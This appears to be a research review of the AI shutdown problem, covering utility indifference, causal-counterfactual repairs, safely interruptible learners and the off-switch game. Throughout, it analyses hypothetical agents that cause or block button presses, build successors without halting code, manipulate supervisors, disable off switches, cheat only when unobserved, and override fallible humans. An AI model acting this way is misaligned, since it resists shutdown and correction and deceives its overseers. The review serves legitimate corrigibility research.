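The article attributes the formula with θ to Armstrong's 2010 report, but the report contains a different formula. Armstrong subtracts U(E1) and adds U(E0), which are both conditional averages of a single utility function. The report has no maxima and no separate utility function for shutdown.

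A correction based on the maximum and one based on the average can lead to different behaviour if the agent makes mistakes. Suppose that, if nobody presses the button, the agent will choose between options worth 10 and 2, and will pick the better one half the time, for an average of 6. A correction based on the average makes a press worth 6 as well. A correction based on the maximum makes a press worth 10, provided the agent shuts down properly, so the agent would prefer that someone press the button. The two corrections are equal for an agent that always picks the best option.

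Armstrong's formula also has the minus sign, in front of U(E1), with the same effect. If the agent makes the worlds with X = 1 worse, the correction rises to match. This mattered less in 2010, because Armstrong wanted the explosives to destroy the machine and did not ask it to carry out any shutdown routine of its own. It matters more once designers add a U_S that they want the agent to respect, so the argument applies fully to the 2015 function, which has conditional averages and no maxima in its correction term.

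Later work suggests that the problem isn't limited to one badly chosen formula. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* argues that no agent can robustly and coherently satisfy both a weak form of indifference to an event such as shutdown and a condition that its bets be sane. The second condition constrains the agent's choices between actions that make the event equally likely, like the two arms that each press the button half the time. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), Nayebi also judges that utility indifference fails to ensure that successors inherit obedience. He proves that no single reward function can meet all five requirements across a broad class of environments. But his agents can permanently replace their own rewards with a higher constant. The coin example doesn't need that option, so his result doesn't explain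 the arm.

### What it took to find the failures

Someone who has never met the designers can find the arm by calculation if they accept Theorem 4. The calculation uses only the probabilities of the four cases and their values under U_N, none of which measures what people want from the agent. The same person can judge the arm a failure by requirement 3, which forbids an incentive to cause a press.

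Similarly, Theorem 6 predicts that the agent will leave out the halting code, and requirement 4 explicitly forbids that omission. The example of the alarmed supervisors also needs a model of human behaviour, because the calculation depends on the supervisors pressing the button when they see the new method. Their reasons for pressing it don't affect the calculation, and requirement 2 already forbids an incentive to stop them.

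Requirement 5, that the agent otherwise maximize U_N, is harder to classify. By Theorem 5, the agent chooses its first action exactly as a U_N maximizer would if it believed that nobody would press the button. Soares and colleagues accept that this meets the requirement "for an appropriate interpretation", but add that the agent does so in an undesirable way. Much of what they disliked also breached requirements 2 and 3, so those breaches alone could explain the remark.

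Suppose the supervisors already press the button after any failed job, so the robot can get it pressed without using an arm or making a threat. The robot gambles, giving up a certain 9 units for a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10. Requirement 3 may not cover this, since the robot hasn't touched the button or tried to provoke anyone, although its choice makes a press far more likely. The robot has complied if "maximize U_N" means maximizing it while believing that nobody will press, but if it means maximizing it with accurate beliefs, the robot has given up nearly all the value of its work. The paper's wording fits both readings, and a critic who rejects the first has to rely on what the designers wanted the robot's work for.

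## What did the repairs to indifference miss?

The 2015 correction term gave an agent a reason to have its button pressed whenever things went badly, and it cancelled any penalty for building machines that ignore the button. Researchers then tried several repairs, each of which makes the agent disregard some information about the press, such as how likely it is or what led up to it. Most of the objections to these repairs came from cases where that information mattered.

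### Expecting the signal to fail

In his 2015 paper on value selection, Armstrong describes an agent that maximizes a utility function u until a signal tells it to switch to another function, v. To apply this to shutdown, let u be U_N and v be U_S. The signal passes through a random device that has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently. If the signal gets through, the agent's utility becomes

v − E(v | switch) + E(u | blocked) + C.

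Here E(v | switch) is the v the agent expects if it switches, E(u | blocked) is the u it would expect if the device had blocked the signal, and C is a constant left over from earlier switches. On average the first two terms cancel, so before the switch the agent cares only about E(u | blocked). It gains nothing by stopping or causing the signal.

This removes the incentive to build the arm that presses the button when a coin lands tails. The agent calculates the correction after the coin has landed. If the device had blocked the signal, the coin would still have shown tails, so the correction adds nothing and the arm is useless. The device has the same role as the quantum measurement in Armstrong's 2010 report.

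The drawback is that the agent plans as if the device will block every signal. One of Armstrong's lemmas covers an agent that can raise u now or raise it more later, and knows that it will switch to v in between. Suppose it can gain 10 units today or 11 tomorrow, and the signal comes tonight. It waits for the 11 units, switches to v overnight and never does the work that would have raised u. It would also accept a bet that loses it 1,000 units of u if the signal gets through and gains it 1 unit if the device blocks the signal, even if the device blocks only one signal in a million. Soares and colleagues complained of bad gambles like these.

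Soares and colleagues also say that Armstrong's version preserves shutdown behaviour, but his published formula doesn't seem to support this. In the construction example, Armstrong's agent still leaves out the halting code to get 100 units instead of 99.9, because the million-unit penalty for runaway machines cancels out between v and E(v | switch). Armstrong mentions in a footnote that the agent might create subagents without the value-updating component. He also writes that the agent would sacrifice anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain now. He calls this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", because indifference requires it, but he acknowledges that people may not want it.

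Requirement 4 already forbids leaving out the halting code, but the agent that waits for tomorrow is harder to fault under the formal definitions. By Armstrong's theorem, the agent acts as a pure u maximizer before the switch, and a u maximizer that expected to remain one would also wait. The waiting counts as a failure only if we add the assumption that the designers wanted the work done.

### Fixing the probability of a press

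A simpler idea, which Arbital's article on utility indifference discusses, drops the correction term. The agent gives the two utility functions fixed weights, whatever the real chance of a press:

0.75 × E(U_N | no press) + 0.25 × E(U_S | press).

The agent behaves as if a press always had a probability of 25%, which is meant to stop it from trying to change that probability. If the designers value shutdown at c, normal work is now worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25c to the factory robot, and hiding or faking a fault is worth 0.75 × 9 + 0.25c, so the robot works normally whatever c is. The fixed weights also help with the halting code, because nothing cancels the penalty for leaving it out any more. The construction project is worth 0.75 × 99.9, or about 75, with the code and 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 1,000,000 = −249,925 without it, so the agent writes the code.

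The article's objection involves an asteroid that has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. Suppose, using invented values, that U_N is 100 if it misses and 0 if it hits, while U_S is 0 either way. If the agent leaves the button alone, and people press it for reasons unrelated to the asteroid, the agent's score is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75. But the agent can also take control of the button and commit to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. The asteroid then misses whenever the button isn't pressed, so the score rises to 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 0 = 75.

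The asteroid is as likely to hit as before, and the real chance of a press is now 99%, but the agent acts as if its commitment had cut the chance of an impact to 25%. With a lottery ticket, it would commit to pressing the button if the ticket lost, and act as if it had a 75% chance of winning. The agent is managing the news, as the 2015 agent did. Its motive isn't that an impact is less bad under U_S, since here an impact is worth 0 under both functions. This behavior follows from the formula, and requirement 3 already forbids an incentive to cause a press.

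### Actions that match their own forecast

The weight of 25% is arbitrary, so one might use the agent's real probability of a press instead. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered a rule under which the agent looks for a stable action. An action is stable if it is the best one available when the probability of a press is held fixed at the value that action would produce.

Such an action may not exist. Suppose both utility functions now give 100 if the asteroid misses and 0 if it hits. The agent can commit to pressing the button if the asteroid hits, commit to pressing it if the asteroid misses, or leave the button alone.

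| Plan | Score if the weight on a press is 1% | Score if the weight is 99% | Real chance of a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press if it hits | **99** | 1 | 99% |
| Press if it misses | 1 | **99** | 1% |
| Leave the button alone | 1 | 1 | Depends on people |

If the agent thinks a press is unlikely, it commits to pressing the button after a hit. That commitment makes a press almost certain, so the opposite commitment looks better, and adopting it makes a press unlikely again. Leaving the button alone always scores 1, and one of the two commitments always scores higher.

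Olah and Taylor's actual proposal cuts the link between the press and its causes. It uses an idea from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguished seeing that something is the case from reaching in and making it so. Pearl writes do(B) for the second. Taylor's post *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* gives the formula

v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], with A ~ d, A′ ~ d′, B ~ P(B | do(A)) and C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B)).

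Here d is the agent's plan, which may assign probabilities to several actions, and d′ is an alternative. The agent works out how likely a press B would be under d. It then imagines following d′ while something outside the world sets the button to B, and calculates the outcome C. Plan d is stable if no alternative scores higher. In the asteroid example, the asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting under every plan, and a press imposed from outside carries no information about it, so the agent has no reason to tie the button to the asteroid.

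Taylor illustrates the rule with a game in which people shut the AI down for making ten paperclips.

| Action | Does a press follow? | Utility with no press | Utility with a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

If the agent treats the chance of a button press as fixed, then whatever that chance is, shutting down at once does at least as well as pressing the button, and making ten paperclips does at least as well as destroying it. The rule therefore removes the incentives to press or destroy the button, as intended. But no single action is stable. If the agent shuts down at once, nobody presses the button, so it would have done better to make paperclips, but if it makes paperclips, people press the button, and it would have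 done better to shut down.

Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a stable mixture of actions always exists. For the mixture to be stable in this game, the agent must shut down at once half the time and make ten paperclips the other half, which gives each action a score of 5. Its real utility is 0 either way, because it makes no paperclips when nobody presses the button and ignores the button when people press it.

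The game may be an unfair test of the rule because it offers no action that is both useful and obedient. In a longer version, the agent has ten steps, makes at most one paperclip per step, and faces a button press after the eighth. Its utility after a press is the number of steps it spends shut down. A commenter on Taylor's post calculated that, under a revised form of the rule, the agent would shut down immediately with probability 4/9 and otherwise work until people pressed the button. The real expected utility of that plan is 5/9 × 2 = 10/9. An agent that stopped after seven paperclips would never alarm anyone and would get 7 under the same utility function.

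### A die inside the button

Taylor later described a physical device that imitates the causal rule, and used it to find two further problems. Someone rolls a loaded three-sided die out of the agent's sight to decide how the button behaves. With a tiny probability, say one in a million, a hidden mechanism jams the button so that nobody can push it. With the same probability, another mechanism pushes it automatically. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent gets U_N only in the jammed cases and U_S only in the automatic ones, and gives the two equal weight.

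Nothing anyone does to the button matters in those rare cases, so the agent has no reason to press it or guard it. It still obeys the button. If it sees the button up, it cares only about the jammed case, so it pursues U_N. If it sees the button down, it pursues U_S.

The first problem is that the agent accepts bad bets. In the cases that count for the agent, the state of the button does not depend on whether people tried to press it. Suppose somebody offers a bet whose stakes count equally under U_N and U_S. Each time a person pushes the button, the agent wins 2 units if the button stays up and loses 1 if it goes down. The agent treats the two results as equally likely, so it expects to gain half a unit per push, but it actually loses the bet on all but about one push in a million.

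Taylor credits the second problem to Eliezer Yudkowsky. If people push the button and it jams, they will try to stop the AI some other way, perhaps with bombs. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they will want to shut it down, and that bombing would cut U_N from 100 to 0. In the jammed cases, the agent expects a U_N of 80. If it can persuade people in advance never to use bombs, at a loss of 5, it expects 95. It therefore manipulates them, even though the button hardly ever jams. The designers could ask people not to use bombs if the button fails, but Taylor thought this solution brittle and unrealistic.

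Yudkowsky couldn't have seen this problem from the formula alone. He also had to know that people whose button is broken will try something else, as one of Armstrong's readers had noticed in 2010. The five requirements concern only the button, so they don't settle whether the behaviour is a fault. The description in words, however, forbids manipulating the programmers. Taylor traced both problems to the agent ignoring nearly everything that might really happen, which leaves it with strange beliefs about how the button relates to people's intentions. She was unsure whether any version of indifference could avoid this.

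### Ignoring the hand that reaches for the button

An earlier complaint, in a comment on Taylor's post, used another small game. A fair coin is flipped, the AI makes either a paperclip or a staple, and then someone presses the button if the coin showed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 2 if it isn't, and otherwise they are worth nothing.

An AI that can see the coin should make paperclips on heads and staples on tails, which earns 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5 on average. Under the causal rule, however, the press is imposed from outside, so the coin gives no information about it. The rule therefore treats the product and the press as independent and values this plan at only 0.5 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2) = 1.25. It values making paperclips every time at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the AI always makes paperclips and earns one unit less on average than it could.

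Another participant accepted the calculation and thought the result was right. They argued that the coin matters only because of its effect on the button, and the whole purpose of the rule was to make the AI ignore what happens through the button. The commenter answered that an AI should also be able to react to events that go together with a press without trying to influence the press, and that the example showed the rule failing this requirement.

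To motivate this requirement, the commenter described people who visibly reach for the button several turns before they press it, perhaps because lightning has unexpectedly struck the AI or because the AI has started to make too many paperclips. The commenter imagined that a well-built AI would notice that people were about to shut it down, think "guess my goal is wrong", and immediately begin a safe shutdown to avoid doing more damage. The existing formal proposals didn't produce that behaviour.

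This complaint draws on three kinds of knowledge. According to the calculation, the AI will carry on, and according to a model of human behaviour, people who reach for a button usually press it. Neither gives the AI a reason to conclude that its goal is wrong or to limit the damage early. For that, it would also need to know why people install shutdown buttons and what they hope to prevent by using them.

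This reason isn't among the five requirements, and the fifth conflicts with it, because an agent that stops work when it sees a hand move, before anyone has pressed the button, is no longer maximizing U_N. The designers' hope for a system that understands that it may be flawed comes closer, but they gave no test for it. The commenter seems to have derived the new requirement from a picture of good reasoning. The two participants agreed about what the AI would do but disagreed about whether it was a defect, so more calculation could not have settled the matter.

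### Learners that cannot learn about interruption

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) moved the problem to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. MIRI called this a new angle of attack on corrigibility in *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016). Orseau and Armstrong's example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside for a reward of 0.6 or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and then a person switches the robot off and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. The robot may learn to stay inside, although its designers consider the outdoor job more important.

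Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, as if the agent had decided to stop. They call a learner safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it comes to act as well as an agent that will never be interrupted again. The definition allows some early attempts to interrupt to fail, so that the learner can explore, but the chance that an attempt succeeds must approach certainty.

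Whether a learner meets this definition depends on how it updates its estimates. Both Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, keep a table with a value for each action in each situation. After an action they move its value towards

reward + γ × value of the next action,

where γ discounts later rewards. Q-learning uses the best next action in its table, and Sarsa uses the action that actually came next. In a simplified version of the warehouse, the robot makes one trip with no discounting. Going out earns nothing in itself. Once outside, carrying a box earns 1 and stopping earns 0.

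- Q-learning values the trip at 0 + 1 = 1, because the best action outside is to carry a box. An interruption teaches it only that stopping outside earns 0. The trip beats sorting at 0.6, so the robot goes out.
- Sarsa values the trip at 0 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, because half the time the next action was a forced stop. It stays inside.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, given certain conditions on exploration, and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa can be made safely interruptible with a small change, in which its update uses an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the interruption imposed.

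Newspapers reported Orseau and Armstrong's work as a big red button for dangerous AI. Arbital's article objects that the property depends on a limitation of Q-learning, which assumes that it will always take its best action next and so cannot represent a future in which someone has stopped it. An advanced system that understood people and switches would probably not have this limitation. The proofs also leave out agents that can rewrite their own code, so they don't address whether an agent would keep its shutdown routine. The article adds that, as far as its writers knew, neither Orseau nor Armstrong had claimed to solve the general problem.

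Orseau and Armstrong also went beyond simple learners, proving that an ideal agent, which no real computer could run, can be made safely interruptible in a weaker, long-run average sense. This agent learns to act well in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. They offered the result as a counterexample to the worry that a highly intelligent agent would resist shutdown, and it shows that great skill at learning and planning doesn't by itself produce resistance. But the agent is still blind to interruption, because it makes its plans on the assumption that it will be free to carry them out.

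Orseau and Armstrong listed limits of their work. They assumed that the designers already had a correct reward function, whereas the 2015 paper began with a function that nobody trusts. They didn't know whether every learning method could be made interruptible. They also considered an agent that people switch off at 2 a.m. every night. Designers would want it to prepare its tasks so that the break does little harm, and Orseau and Armstrong thought this might require "a completely different solution". An agent that acts as if it will never be interrupted has no reason to prepare, just as the agent under the causal rule has no reason to react to the approaching hand.

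Later experiments showed that ignoring interference in this way can also harm the agent. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, trained four learners in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves become random. Q-learning and a version of Sarsa with the repaired update left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Ordinary Sarsa and an evolutionary method, which searches directly for behaviour that earns the most reward, avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Each learner treats the two kinds of interference alike because both prevent its chosen action from being carried out. Designers can get the right behaviour in both worlds by recording the drunken moves as part of the environment, but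 they have to decide in advance which kinds of interference the agent should ignore.

In a third test, the agent could cheat at a task for extra reward, either in simulation or in reality. The supervisor first ran the agent's policy in simulation and stopped the real attempt if the agent cheated there. The evolutionary method earned the most reward by learning to do the task honestly in simulation and cheat in reality. Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa tried to cheat in both, kept getting caught, and earned the least. Langlois and Everitt still judged these two arguably preferable, because their failures made the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor. That preference must come from what the supervisor wants to find out, since the reward function ranks the two last.

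## Why does the off-switch game depend on human rationality?

The repairs to indifference made the agent disregard something about the press. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats the press as information. Its robot tries to maximize a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is, so if the person reaches for the switch, the robot has evidence that its plan is bad. The commenter on Taylor's post wanted much the same reaction from an AI that sees a hand approaching its button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot has a positive reason to leave its switch working, assuming that the person always makes the right choice.

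### The game

The off-switch game is a simple assistance game, a model in which a robot maximizes a person's utility function, which the person knows and the robot must infer. The robot has thought of an action that is worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability for each value U might have. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, which is worth U. Disabling the off switch is one way of doing this.
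- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

In the off-switch game, the robot decides whether the person gets a say. Dylan Hadfield-Menell explained in an interview with Filan (2021) that the model was meant to measure a system's incentive to bypass oversight, so it needed an option without oversight.

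A rational person lets the robot go ahead if U is zero or more and switches it off if U is negative. Theorem 1 states that with such a person, waiting is never worse for the robot than the better of its other two options. To prove it, write E for the average over the robot's beliefs:

Value of waiting = E[max(U, 0)].

Value of the best alternative = max(E[U], 0).

The value max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0, which proves the theorem. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than acting at once, because it avoids the harmful cases, and strictly better than switching off, because it keeps the beneficial ones. The robot's incentive to wait, written Δ, is the smaller of these two gains.

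The result depends on the link between the person's answer and U. Suppose lightning decides instead of a person, and allows the action with probability p regardless of U. Waiting is then worth p × E[U], which is never more than the robot could get by choosing the better of acting at once and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point this out, and compare it to the 2015 result, in which the agent was at best indifferent to its button.

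### Booking a hotel for Alice

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from *Human Compatible*, a book Stuart Russell wrote after co-authoring *The Off-Switch Game*. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. There is a 60% chance that she would like the hotel, with an average value of 30, and a 40% chance that she would dislike it, with an average value of −20. Booking at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 20 = 10. If Rob asks first, Alice turns down the hotel whenever she would dislike it, so asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

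Russell's example has no mistakes in it. As an added illustration, suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not she would like the hotel. She then approves a good hotel with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so asking is worth

0.6 × 30 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 18 − 26e.

This is more than 10 only if e is below 8/26, or about 31%. If Alice errs more often than that, Rob books without asking.

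Neth changes the example to make Rob more confident. Rob now believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, so he is 90% sure that she would like it.

| | Rob's beliefs from −40 to 60 | Rob's beliefs from −10 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Booking at once | 10 | 40 |
| Asking, if Alice never errs | 18 | 40.5 |
| Asking, if Alice errs with probability e | 18 − 26e | 40.5 − 41e |
| Error rate at which Rob stops asking | About 31% | About 1.2% |

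The limit of 1.2% is Neth's result, and the 31% comes from applying his model of error to Russell's original range. Neth's limit is so much lower because a confident Rob has little to gain from Alice's veto. Only one hotel in ten is bad, and a bad one loses her 5 on average, so a perfect veto is worth 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 per booking. Wrongly rejecting a good hotel loses her 45 on average. Neth notes that for any error rate above zero, the limit falls below that rate if Rob is confident enough.

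Rob may stop asking even if it believes Alice's refusals are usually right. Suppose she is wrong 2% of the time and Rob considers 1,000 such hotels, of which 900 are good and 100 are bad. She would reject 18 of the good ones and 98 of the bad ones, so about 84% of her refusals would be correct. But overriding all of them would gain her 18 × 45 = 810 and lose her 98 × 5 = 490, so Rob does better by its own estimate if it overrides her every time.

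Neth uses the same error rate to distinguish hearing Alice's answer from being bound by it, which the original paper had treated as nearly the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their theorem to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a rational agent's decisions worse on average. With a 2% error rate, Rob would still lose nothing by hearing Alice's answer, since it could then book the hotel anyway and get the usual 40. Deferring means being bound by her answer, which is worth 40.5 − 0.82 = 39.68. If Alice is always right, this difference disappears, because Rob would never want to go against her answer.

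### What the original paper said about mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that people make mistakes. Their introduction limits the claim to people who are not too irrational, and they later call full rationality a strong assumption that often fails. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. They thought a responsible car would not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler can't judge whether it is doing it properly.

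"The Off-Switch Game" proves that if the robot is certain of U, the action's value to the person, then waiting is optimal only if the person is rational. A robot that is sure its action is worth 10, and that expects the person to block it wrongly 1% of the time, gets 9.9 on average by waiting and 10 by acting. Because the robot is already certain of the action's value, it learns nothing from the person's decision, and waiting only adds the risk of being wrongly blocked.

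For the cases in between, they used a model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The person lets the robot go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a more error-prone person. If β is 10, Alice would wrongly reject a hotel worth 45 to her only about 1% of the time, but would wrongly approve one worth −5 about 38% of the time.

This makes the robot more tolerant of mistakes. If Rob's beliefs run from −10 to 90 and Alice errs in this way, Rob keeps asking until β reaches about 6.6 (calculated numerically), where Alice is wrong about roughly 8% of the hotels. If she were equally likely to be wrong about important and unimportant hotels, he would stop asking at 1.2%. How often people err is therefore not enough to predict what the robot will do.

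Theorem 2 gives the robot's incentive to wait if its beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C).

Here π′(U) is how quickly the chance of approval rises as U rises, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of the person's choice as evidence, which is larger if the robot is more uncertain or the person's approval follows U more closely. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. The robot leaves the decision to the person only if the first term is larger than the second.

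Making the robot very uncertain, so that it always waits, would also make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that a robot is hard to correct if it is overconfident, but ineffective if it is underconfident. They tested this in a simulation with customers who had different tastes. The robot produced the most value when it was exactly as uncertain as its evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but lowered that value, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

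### Any kind of mistake

Real mistakes may not follow this curve, and a robot's beliefs may not follow a normal distribution. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed both assumptions. Since the person has only two options, any kind of error comes down to some probability of choosing the worse one. They showed that the robot's best move depends on just five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the probability that the person chooses correctly in each of those cases. In their proof, waiting is worth

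p₊ × r₊ × u₊ + p₋ × (1 − r₋) × u₋,

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the action is good or bad, u₊ and u₋ are its average values in those cases, and r₊ and r₋ are the probabilities that the person chooses correctly. (The theorem itself, in the version of June 2017, has r₋ in place of 1 − r₋, which would mean that a perfectly rational person approves every bad action.)

This formula allows wrong refusals and wrong approvals to have different rates, which turns out to matter a great deal for Rob. With beliefs from −10 to 90, asking is worth

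40.5 × (1 − chance of a wrong refusal) − 0.5 × (chance of a wrong approval).

If Alice never refuses a good hotel, this is at least 40, so Rob has no reason to bypass her even if she approves every bad one. If she never approves a bad hotel, Rob still stops asking once she refuses about 1.2% of good ones. A confident robot therefore has a reason to bypass people who might switch it off by mistake, but not people who might fail to switch it off when they should.

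Wängberg and colleagues obtained their result by treating a fallible person as a perfectly rational one with a randomly chosen utility function. With some probability the person has the usual utility function, and otherwise its exact opposite. Someone who wants the hotel and refuses it by mistake behaves just like someone who doesn't want it and refuses it on purpose. Treating the two alike simplifies the mathematics, but it also raises the question of how anyone could tell them apart.

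### Should the robot obey?

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extended the question from a single veto to a long series of orders. In each round, a person orders the robot to take one of several actions, and the robot decides whether to obey. The value of each action is a weighted sum of its features. The person knows the weights, and the robot tries to infer them from the orders. The simulations used ten actions per round and ten features, all with randomly drawn values. The simulated person was more likely to order better actions but sometimes ordered worse ones.

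Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. If the person makes mistakes, the robot can learn their general preferences from many orders and use them to choose better actions than the latest order calls for, but it gains from this only if it sometimes disobeys. In the long run, it obeys only the orders that are best for the person. The more mistakes the person makes, the longer the robot takes to learn what they want, but the more it eventually gains by disobeying.

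They use another car example to show why this might be welcome. The car should let its owner take over if she thinks it is driving too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

These results assume that the robot has the right list of features. In the simulations, a robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it should have, but still did better than one that always obeyed. A robot that lacked some of the features obeyed too little and could do worse than one that always obeyed. For example, suppose the robot scores three actions on two features as (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the person orders the second action, no set of weights makes it the single best choice, so the robot disobeys even on the first round. The person may have a good reason that involves a third feature, but the robot can't represent that feature, so it treats the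 order as a mistake.

Milli and colleagues looked for ways to reduce this danger. In one method, the robot uses the weights that make the orders so far most probable, ignoring its earlier beliefs about the weights. Such a robot obeys the first order whenever some set of weights could justify it, and makes the same choices whether or not it correctly estimates how error-prone the person is. A robot can also check whether its list of features is missing any. In one test, the robot obeyed its first ten orders regardless, while counting how many it would have obeyed if each had been the first. If it would have disobeyed many of them, it concluded that it was missing features and kept obeying. Milli and colleagues recommended that robots eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

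### A switch for people who make mistakes

*The Off-Switch Game* states in its abstract that AI systems should not adopt subgoals that "prevent a human from switching them off". Every supervisor is fallible, so designers with this goal want a switch that works when a fallible person presses it. Theorem 1 covers only a person who always decides correctly whether to press the switch. With anyone else, the robot may prefer to act at once, for instance by disabling the switch.

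When Rob bypasses Alice, it acts before she has answered. In the example with 1,000 hotels, this prevents her 98 correct refusals as well as her 18 wrong ones.

One objection is that ignoring a mistaken press may serve the person who made it. If Rob's beliefs are accurate, Alice gets 0.32 more per hotel on average when Rob doesn't ask, and she might well prefer that. Neth accepts that Rob is acting rationally given its beliefs, but replies that this reasoning looks acceptable only if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. The game was supposed to help designers who can't specify a person's utility function correctly, and specifying the right initial beliefs about that function is presumably just as hard.

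A small change in Rob's beliefs can greatly change when it asks Alice. Suppose Rob gives a 1% chance to the booking being a disaster worth −1,000, and otherwise believes what it did before. If Alice's error rate is e, asking is then worth about 40.1 − 50.6e and booking at once is worth 29.6, so Rob asks until her error rate reaches about 21%. Without the 1% chance of disaster, Rob would stop asking at an error rate of 1.2%. If a disaster really is possible and Rob's designers didn't account for it, Rob will bypass Alice when she most needs the switch. Neth gives Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A robot confident in that plan might carry it out without asking.

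Filan raised a similar worry in the interview. He called the robot's behaviour calculated deference, since it weighs the person's judgment against its own, and said he hoped for a robot that obeys even when it thinks the person is wrong. Hadfield-Menell replied that being able to turn a system off is "a specification of desired behavior", and that his analysis gave no reason to want it. He suggested that the reason to want it depends on how well the designers have identified the features that matter. If they have done this well, as he thought they might for a self-driving car, the robot should weigh the person's judgment against its own. If not, it should simply defer, at least for a long initial period.

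### Telling a mistake from a wish

The first words of Theorem 1 restrict it to a person who follows a rational policy, so its limited scope is clear without knowing anything about people. The calculations of when Rob stops asking are also purely formal. Showing that the limit matters in practice, however, requires knowing that real people make mistakes.

In Filan's interview, Hadfield-Menell argued that someone who only observes what a person does can't tell a real goal from an unwanted tic without some assumption about what is good for that person. Calling a refusal a mistake requires the same kind of assumption, because it means that the person wanted something else.

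An observer can still learn a good deal about Alice's mistakes without knowing what she wants. Suppose the observer asks her about each of many hotels twice, and she contradicts herself about 4% of the time. If her wishes haven't changed between the two questions, one answer in each contradictory pair must be wrong, so she doesn't fit the theorem. If her mistakes are also independent of each other, and each answer has probability e of being wrong, the chance of a contradiction is 2e(1 − e). This is about 4% if e is either 2% or 98%, and at 98% Alice would nearly always ask for the opposite of what she wants. To rule that out, the observer has to assume that people usually choose what they want, but this general assumption doesn't require knowing any particular wish.

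Under the five requirements of 2015, the switch should work even for a mistaken press, because the agent should have no incentive to prevent the button from being pressed, and there is no exception for unwise presses. A critic who accepts these requirements can show that Rob's calculation breaches them without assuming that the designers intended anything more. Taken literally, however, the same requirement also forbids a car to hide its switch from a toddler, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought was the responsible thing to do. The 2015 verbal description refers to correction by the programmers, so it might allow the car's behavior, but it doesn't allow a robot to bypass a programmer who sometimes errs.

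If a robot may ignore a person's refusal because it is serving her, the requirement needs one more exception, and the texts don't settle whether the designers would allow it. Alice might be glad afterwards that Rob ignored her refusal of a good hotel, and still want a switch that works whether or not Rob trusts her judgment. Defending the requirement on those grounds depends on a view about why people want an off switch.

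## When does an uncertain robot stop deferring?

In the hotel example, Rob bypasses Alice because she sometimes gives the wrong answer. Rob would not have that reason if Alice always chose well, but the proof that it will wait for her also assumes three other things. Rob has the right formula for what she might want, it has no better way to learn what she wants than waiting for her decision, and she knows everything relevant that Rob knows. Critics dropped these assumptions one at a time and each time found a case in which the robot stops deferring.

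### A sign error in the reward function

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asked what happens if the programmers make a mistake in the reward function. His robot takes orders from a person and has to learn one number, θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The person knows θ, and the robot assumes that she gives the best order at least 99% of the time. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to her, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. A safe action is worth 1 either way. The robot is certain that its reward formula is right, but in 10% of cases the programmers have mistakenly typed a plus sign, so it believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

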